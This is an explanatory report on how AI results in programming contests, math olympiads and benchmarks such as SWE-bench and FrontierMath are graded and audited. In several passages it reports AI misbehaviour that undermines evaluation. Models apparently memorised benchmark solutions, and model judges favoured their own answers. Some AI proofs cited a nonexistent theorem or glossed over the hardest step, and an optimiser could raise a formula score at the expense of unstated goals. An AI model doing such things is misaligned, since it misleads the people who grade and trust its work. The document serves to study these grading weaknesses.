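The person who runs these tests does not need to be able to solve the problems. Writing the tests takes expertise, because a badly chosen set can let through a program that is wrong or too slow. But the problem setters have months to prepare, and for most problems they need only one correct program to supply the expected outputs. In a heuristic contest they don't even need a good solution, because a formula scores each entry. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) describes a contest in December 2025 in which an AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI devised a method that the problem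 setters had not foreseen, and the formula could still score its plans.

### How the mathematics olympiad scores a proof

Proofs are harder to score because someone has to read them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days. Each is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Each problem has a marking scheme that fixes the credit for each kind of partial progress. Mathematicians called coordinators read every contestant's proofs and agree on the scores with the leaders of that contestant's national team.

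Coordinators can reliably mark solutions to the hardest problem in the exam even if they would have failed to solve it themselves. They know a solution in advance, work in groups, and can spend longer on a doubtful step than an exam allows. Following a proof is also usually easier than finding one.

Unlike someone running a test program, a coordinator has to understand the answer. The marking scheme covers only the expected approaches, so a proof that takes a new route needs checking from the beginning. A proof can also read well but be circular. The graders in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted many persuasive wrong answers, even with the source text in front of them. Trained mathematicians should be much harder to fool because of their skill, but no contest rule would protect a weaker marker from being fooled. The grader of a proof can therefore be a weaker contestant than whoever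 wrote it, but must still be skilled enough to check it.

### Programming results

| Contest | System | System's result | Human result | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 | Best team 11 | Official ICPC judge |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 | Best team 11 | Official AI track |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Equivalent to 6th | Five contestants higher | Rank announced by OpenAI |
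| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 | Best 498.27 | Contest platform, unsupervised |
| AtCoder heuristic finals 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 1st | AtCoder |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI | 1st | All 804 lower | AtCoder |
| AtCoder heuristic finals 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | All lower | AtCoder |
| AtCoder algorithm finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | Best 4,300 | AtCoder exhibition match |

OpenAI's ICPC system received the problems in the same format as the students and had the same five hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions in parallel with those of the human teams. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, and Google's system, with 10, would have placed second (AiNews, 2025). Ticong's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind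 Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours. One of the ten was a problem that no human team solved. The 2026 finals are scheduled for 15 to 20 November in Dubai, so there is no result for this year yet.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI's 2024 system placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later, according to an OpenAI researcher, its system placed ahead of all but five of 330 human contestants. In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia ran their system during the contest, before the problems became public. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 against nearly 400 contestants. Nvidia's system scored 37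 points more, and its developers believe it was the first AI to outscore the best human at an IOI.

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2025, OpenAI's model led the heuristic division for most of the ten hours before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. For the 2026 heuristic final, the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system still won, and that Dębiak guessed humans would need at least a few more days of work to close the gap.

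The algorithm division, which asks for exact solutions, followed the next day. OpenAI's 2025 models had not been good enough to enter it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the 2026 system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. It solved one of those two, problem C, quickly, but needed about three hours for problem D and longer for problem E.

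Specialists have also misjudged what would be hard for a model. The person who wrote the December 2025 problem thought it would be extremely difficult for language models, but Sakana's agent won that contest. This kind of error affects only how interesting the match is in a contest, but it could lead specialists who grade a benchmark by hand to look for mistakes in the wrong places.

### Mathematics results

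For a mathematical proof, a claimed score is only as good as whoever marked it, and the markers have varied a lot.

| Olympiad | System | Claimed score | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 of 42 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
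| 2026 | Huawei, Celia | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot | 42 of 42 each | An investor's agents, based on Anthropic's Claude |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 in 2025, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, but the two scores do not have the same standing. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. They knew the kind of problem well but worked for the company making the claim. A score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold. Each system had solved five problems completely and earned nothing for the sixth, so losing a single point for a careless step would have reduced its medal to silver.

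In 2026 the contest took place in Shanghai, and seven of 666 contestants had perfect scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit their answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, says that it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. Huawei also claimed full marks. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the official process covered both Chinese entries. The perfect scores therefore do not depend only on the companies' own marking, but the public account of how the entries ran comes from the companies.

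The four other perfect scores are much weaker evidence. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to the models himself, and Jurnalul reports that agents based on Claude graded the proofs. One of the four models came from Anthropic, Claude's developer. In the German medical study, most model judges favoured their own answers. Nobody has shown that the Claude-based agents did the same, and the proofs may all be correct. But the scores are reliable only if the agents would have noticed any gap in a proof, and the results include no human marking to show whether they could. Jurnalul notes that much of the international press treated the six results as equivalent.

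If the scores are right, the olympiad has a ceiling effect, because six systems with 42 points each cannot be ranked. At the ICPC, only penalty time could separate two systems that both solved all 12 problems, and penalty time measures speed and wrong submissions, not the ability to solve harder problems. Heuristic contests avoid the ceiling because their scores have no fixed maximum, so they could still be used to compare AI systems long after humans can no longer win.

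### Hardware, attempts and official status

AI entrants in recent contests have mostly had the same amount of time as people, but the other conditions are much harder to match. For example, teams of three students share a keyboard at the ICPC, while Nvidia's system had up to 760 graphics processors at the IOI.

The system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem and submitted the permitted 50. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote about 200 candidates, and software picked ten that differed from one another to submit. The scores on each subtask went into the prompt for the next round, along with some of the earlier programs. In the fifth and last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates, as well as code to generate test inputs. The system ran every working candidate on 100 of these inputs to choose the final ten. Xu could also submit 50 programs, but he could not write 1,800 candidates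 to choose from.

Ficek and colleagues measured how much these attempts affected scores on the previous year's problems. The table gives average scores for the general version of their larger model, before they adapted it for the live contest.

| Procedure on the IOI 2025 problems | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| One program per problem | 304 |
| First round, ten submissions | 343.9 |
| Five rounds, 50 submissions | 502 |
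| Gold medal threshold | 438.3 |

With one attempt per problem, the model was far from a gold medal. To generate more programs, the developers ran the live system at reduced numerical precision, which let it write 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

The same gap affects claims for small models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from Nvidia, reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems of the IMO, the IOI and the ICPC by an open model with 30 billion parameters. When Ficek and colleagues gave that model a single attempt at each IOI problem, it earned 37.2% of the points, or about 223 out of 600. Both results can be right, because the model had many attempts in the gold-medal result. The medal claims also came months after the contests, when the problems were already public, so contamination is possible in a way it would not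 be for a live entry.

Ficek and colleagues describe their IOI result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. That description seems fair, because a contest between one teenager and 760 processors shows little about whether a machine reasons more efficiently than Xu. But the hardware doesn't make the winning programs less correct, and a specialist would find them just as hard to grade whether the system made one attempt or thousands. Winning doesn't have to be expensive either. Sakana's agent won its four-hour contest with about $1,300 worth of calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

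A single win can also be luck. After the IOI, Nvidia's team ran its standard procedure five more times on the same problems and got scores between 495.0 and 545.8. The average, 521.7, was well above Xu's score, but the lowest was below it. Sakana's agent is a clearer example. According to CNews, it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among AtCoder's active users. The case that AI systems now outperform top contestants depends on repeated wins by different developers in several formats, and by the summer of 2026 there were enough to be convincing.

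Official status matters less for programs than for proofs, but it still matters. The IOI did not supervise Nvidia's run or include it in the rankings, so readers have to take the company's word that the system had no human help or internet access. The conditions at the ICPC are disputed. AiNews writes that the rules held AI systems to the same conditions as the human teams. But a commenter on a Codeforces blog post by jonathanirvings quoted a press release as saying that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The commenter suspected that OpenAI had better conditions than Google, whose system had worked in a near copy of the real contest. Extra computing power would not have let a wrong program pass the tests, but it could explain part of the difference between OpenAI's 12 solved problems and Google's 10.

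OpenAI sponsored the 2026 AtCoder event in which its system took part. Software does the scoring, so a sponsor has little opportunity to influence it. A sponsor could more easily influence the choice of problems, but those in the heuristic division were chosen to favour the humans.

### From contest problems to ordinary work

Google DeepMind (2025) describes ICPC teams as "solving real-world coding problems", which overstates the resemblance between contests and programming work. A contest problem comes with a complete description, and its setters know that it can be solved within the limits. A programmer at a company often has to find out what a customer wants, change code that other people wrote, and keep it maintainable for colleagues. Contests give no points for readable or secure code, and nobody has to use or maintain the program after the tests have run.

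The systems also benefit from the contest's automatic verdicts. At the IOI, Nvidia's model received feedback after each round on which subtasks it had solved. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a submission either passes or fails, the larger model solved an average of 9.0 problems at first and 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues think that a pass-or-fail result gives the model less information. Ordinary projects often provide even less, unless someone has already written good tests. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real software projects, are closer to daily work but also depend on the quality of their tests.

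Training may widen the gap. Ficek and colleagues drew on 22,000 past contest problems, and few other kinds of work have such a large archive of clearly stated, automatically scored tasks. They warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each contest, which makes its results somewhat better evidence of general ability.

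Heuristic contests are probably the best guide to commercial work. Sakana's agent had to plan production by machines that make other machines, and CNews compares such tasks to real problems in industry and logistics. A company that can express its goal as a formula may well get better plans from such a system than from its own specialists, and it can check the improvement by calculating the score. But managers of a real factory must first decide how to weigh output against delays, costs and wear on the machines. If the formula leaves out something important, a stronger optimiser may raise the score at its expense, and it still takes someone who knows the factory to notice.

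Olympiad mathematics has a similar limitation. Contestants know that every problem has a proof a well-prepared teenager could find in a few hours. Researchers usually have no such assurance, and part of their skill is choosing which questions to ask. FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, comes closer to research but still scores responses against known answers. An unsolved problem has no known solution or marking scheme, so a referee has to judge a proof without either.

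## Audits of coding tests and mathematical answer keys

A few errors in a test matter little when models do badly on it, but much more when they do well. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 problems are faulty and every correct answer to them is marked wrong. Those problems account for 10 of the 80 failures of a model that solves 20 problems, but 10 of the 15 failures of a model that solves 85. By 2026 the best models were doing roughly this well on widely used tests of programming and mathematics, and the organisations that relied on those tests began to check them for errors.

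### How a software issue becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users report bugs and request features in written notes called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software. SWE-bench uses only issues that programmers have already resolved, so each one has a human solution.

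OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark is scored. The model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Software then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, the regression tests, passes both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the model's change broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

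This method creates hundreds of realistic tasks with little effort, but the tests come from the original pull request, and their author wrote them to check one particular solution. They may depend on names or decisions that are not in the issue. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

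### The tasks that models kept failing

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws.

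The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue. A solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check its behavior.

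In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not describe. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages give a rough upper limit for an honest score:

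138 × 0.594 ≈ 82 faulty problems

82 / 500 = 16.4% of the whole set

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

A programmer who correctly fixed exactly what each issue described, and passed none of the faulty tasks by luck, would score about 84%. A model that scores far above this must have met many requirements it was never given, and the most likely explanation is that it has seen the solutions.

But a model could score above 84%. A programmer might guess the expected name because other functions in the project have similar ones, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, a model that solved them and every sound task would score 449 out of 500, or about 90%. The audit also left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Their tests evidently accept some solutions, so any flawed tests among them are more likely to accept wrong solutions than to reject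 correct ones.

One of GPT-5.2's 31 successes shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from contamination. The tests for a task from the web framework Django needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. A programmer familiar with recent versions of Django might have remembered it too, without having seen the benchmark. Either would have an advantage over someone working only from the task description.

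OpenAI found more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5 knew each task's description, human fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest examples. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key line of a fix after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of an issue and its fix from the task's identifier alone. These examples leave little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

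OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had some interest in retiring the test, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) notes. But the issues and tests are public, so anyone can check the flaws OpenAI describes.

### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

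OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, as a replacement. The test's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter had checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways.

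In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could open the project's files and run its tests, which helped them tell whether the surrounding code clarified a vague request or whether no programmer could have interpreted it correctly. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced engineers formed their own opinions of each task before they could consult the software's analysis.

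Some defects make a task too hard, such as tests that require an unstated detail or a prompt that misleads the model. Others make it too easy, because the tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The table separates tasks whose main problem was weak tests and shows the highest score a model could get without passing any of the other broken tasks.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
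|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main problem: tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other defects | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest score without passing tasks with other defects | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The best model scored 80.3%, which is above both limits. It must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that the agents and the researcher considered too hard or misleading, and more if it failed any of the sound ones. The model may have memorized solutions or correctly guessed what a project's maintainers would want. The reviewers may also have labeled some tasks as broken that a very good programmer could solve.

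The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the results don't show how often they would find fault with unflagged tasks or how many defects the filter missed. The two reviews also agreed on the type of defect in only 74% of cases. Still, an earlier audit by someone outside OpenAI had a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% of the whole set, close to the 23% to 25% with other defects in the table.

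Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Automatic tests can also accept bad code. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who normally decide whether code is good enough, to review 296 changes written by five models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would any other pull request, and did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

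The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided the percentage of tasks for which maintainers would merge a model's changes by 68%, so a score of 34% would become 50%. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

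Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, which automatic tests do not measure. Others did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the software, which a good set of tests should have caught. GPT-5's code had more quality problems than code from Anthropic's models.

The maintainers are specialists in their own code, yet they approved only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had once accepted. Much of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready. As with the physicians, judgments about whether work is basically sound seem to be more consistent than strict yes-or-no decisions. When METR repeated its comparison using the four-fifths standard, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

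METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on how often the tests are at fault. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes from 27 issues and thought the tests had rejected code worth merging for only one issue, whereas OpenAI's engineers found flawed tests in more than half of the problems they examined. This is partly because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's failures came from three projects and included those of weaker models, whose code may simply have been wrong. The maintainers also set a higher standard, because code can do what the issue asks and still not be worth merging. With only 27 issues, the true rate at which tests reject code worth merging could be as high as about 19%.

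METR points out that the comparison between models and people is not fair, because each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a pull request after the maintainers comment on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The changes were also small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. In an earlier METR comparison, the human changes averaged more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

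The study offers only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this difference mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a year old, and a newer model might satisfy maintainers much more often. For the models it covers, the study shows that specialists could still find faults that the tests had missed, at a time when SWE-bench scores suggested that most of the work was done.

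### An answer key with errors in 42% of the problems

A mathematical answer looks much easier to score than a change to a program. Each problem in FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a definite answer, such as a large whole number or an algebraic expression. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and software compares the result with the reference answer. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the test, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of it.

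Other mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample reviewed again, the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared that rate with those of other major benchmarks and promised more review and larger rewards for finding errors.

In January 2026, Epoch corrected two of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The grading software for one problem was at fault, and five versions of OpenAI's models had answered it correctly. The other problem contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also describes a mistake in one of the public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the author had meant to ask a different one.

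Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath Tier 4 on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, which matches the detailed figures.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

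Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public, so Epoch normally calculates scores from the other 41. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old Tier 4.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the correction, and attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. They may explain less of it than that. The scores correspond to about 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version and about 30 of the 41 in the new one. Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so even solving all of them would not account for the 13 additional correct answers. GPT-5.5 had solved a little over half of the problems that needed no correction. If it did equally well on the corrected ones, it would have gained about seven answers and scored around 59%. The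 corrected problems may have been easier than the rest, or the two runs may have used different settings.

In September, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the old version, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those OpenAI had. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically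 significant. Astra's score is too high for access to explain, because it missed only one problem in 41 and so must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones too.

A model can also find help outside its training data. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. A mathematician would be praised for finding the preprint, but the problem's author probably meant to test something else.

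### Models that find the errors

Mathematicians had reviewed FrontierMath for errors from the start, but on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and said people would review them thoroughly before it published new scores. A month later, the share of problems with errors had risen to 42%. abvx writes in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors and that typical ones were lost minus signs, off-by-one counts and mistakes in the checking code, but gives no source.

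| Test | Judged faulty | How suspicious problems came to light | Who made the final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 82 of 138 audited | A model kept failing them | At least six engineers per problem, then another team |
| SWE-bench Pro | 200 or 249 of 731 | Automated filter | A researcher assisted by agents (200); five engineers per task (249) |
| FrontierMath | 147 of 350 | AI-assisted review | Human review, according to Epoch's plan |

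The earlier estimate of 1 error in 20 and the later figure of 42% may not measure exactly the same things, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain. Expert reviewers had probably missed most of the errors. Checking a problem that takes days to solve means either solving it again or following someone else's solution line by line, and a reviewer can easily miss a wrong sign. Confirming an error is much easier once someone has pointed to the line that contains it, so people who could not find the mistakes unaided could still judge whether a model had found a real one.

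Audits that start from the problems models fail, as OpenAI's did with SWE-bench Verified, mostly find errors that lower scores. Reviewers have no reason to suspect a reference answer that is wrong in the same way as the models' answers, or a test that accepts bad code, because the models pass. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed changes that had passed, so they found errors that raise scores.

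OpenAI had tried using models as critics two years earlier. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to point out problems in code. To create examples with known errors, people inserted bugs into ChatGPT-written programs and described them as a reviewer would. On code with naturally occurring bugs, graders preferred the model's criticism to that of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

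CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The audits of 2026 divided the work in much the same way, with a model searching for faults and a person deciding which were real. The main change was that the models now criticised the tests as well as the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, the agents were also more cautious than the engineers and judged 49 fewer tasks to be broken.

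### What replaced the retired tests

No single test has replaced SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, rather than recommending an existing one. Old pull requests grew out of long conversations between people, and the issue, the code and the tests often don't match. OpenAI had earlier pointed to *GDPval* as an example to follow, since specialists write its tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. This approach avoids narrow tests and reduces the risk of contamination, but it again relies on human graders, who sometimes disagree.

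Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index, so that a flaw in any one of them matters less. Its *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest score ever on the mathematics version, at 170, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Combining tests does not help if they share a weakness, as several coding benchmarks built from old pull requests might.

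In mathematics, Epoch AI has turned to problems that nobody has solved. According to its *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed problems that had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board judged whether a solution would interest the field. Epoch includes a problem only if a computer can verify a solution, for example by checking that a constructed object has the required properties. These problems have no reference answers that could be wrong, although the checking software can still contain mistakes. Epoch has since added a separate set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof assistant Lean checks the proofs for this set (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

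Greg Burnham of Epoch argued in May 2026 that a new reasoning benchmark has to give up at least one of four conveniences: using only text, keeping the tasks short, being easy to grade, and having human experts who do better than the models. Tests like *GDPval* give up easy grading. Benchmarks made of unsolved problems have no human expert who already knows the answers, and most models will score zero on most of the problems, so they are a poor way to compare any but the strongest models.

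## Research mathematics: expert referees and machine-checked proofs

Olympiad coordinators know a solution before they read the contestants' proofs, and FrontierMath's software compares each response with a stored answer. An unsolved problem has no known solution to use for comparison. Mathematicians can judge a new proof only by following its argument, and in a specialised field very few can do that without long preparation. The alternative is to rewrite the proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. In 2026, people using either method had to deal with models that wrote proofs much faster than people could read them.

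### A wrong proof that experts first believed

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten but released the answers only in encrypted form, so no model could have trained on them. Kolda, one of the contributors, writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that such problems would normally require at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge.

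The organisers first tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, and two of the proofs held up under expert review. Anyone could then enter. Nobody formally graded the entries, but mathematicians discussed them in an online forum.

OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct, including the one at problem 2. On 20 February, six days after sharing the attempts, the company withdrew its claim about problem 2 in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that the proof was wrong.

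So at least one of the six proofs that passed a first expert reading was wrong. Six is a tiny sample, and those experts were giving quick feedback rather than refereeing. But the organisers' solutions were already public, which should have made the error easier to find than one in a proof of an open problem.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the tests themselves in the second round (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Four systems had up to 24 hours and no human help. Three were harnesses (software that calls a model many times and checks its work), and the fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Several leading models had failed to solve any of the ten problems in a half-hour preliminary test, so the selection somewhat favoured problems that were hard for AI.

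About 30 mathematicians graded the solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each was an expert in the area of one problem, and two or three of them refereed each solution. The solutions carried animal names, such as Ocelot or Badger, instead of the systems' names. This prevented favouritism between systems but not a general prejudice for or against AI, because every solution came from a machine.

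The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When they were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the editors told them to call it minor if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that they would not need to check the correction. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
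|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical fault left it without a solution to problem 6. The first two columns count as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against reading this as a score of 70%, since no single system solved more than six.

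The referees' reports show how they recognised wrong proofs. One solution to problem 4 quoted a theorem equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. All three referees caught this. A solution to problem 3 rested on a false lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample. A solution to problem 5 treated a result that holds almost everywhere as though it held everywhere, an error the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate.

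Many solutions covered the routine steps in detail but the hardest one only briefly, sometimes with the remark that it followed from standard arguments. Someone who checked a few pages at random would mostly have found correct mathematics, whereas an expert knows in advance where the difficulty lies and checks that page first.

The referees also recognised work that was better than they had expected. ProofCouncil solved problem 5 by a different route from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

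These results are good evidence that specialists can still grade research proofs, but the conditions made grading easier. The problems had known solutions of at most eight pages, and some referees compared the AI solutions with them in their reports. Grading is harder without a known solution. In problem 8, one system claimed that a crucial step was in the literature. The referees found that it wasn't, spent a long time trying to prove the step themselves, and concluded only that it was probably true.

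*First Proof*'s organisers accept unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they test, but say none of this money pays the editors.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

In the third round, held in October 2026, a system could lose points for a wrong proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a blank answer earned zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the organisers counted a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

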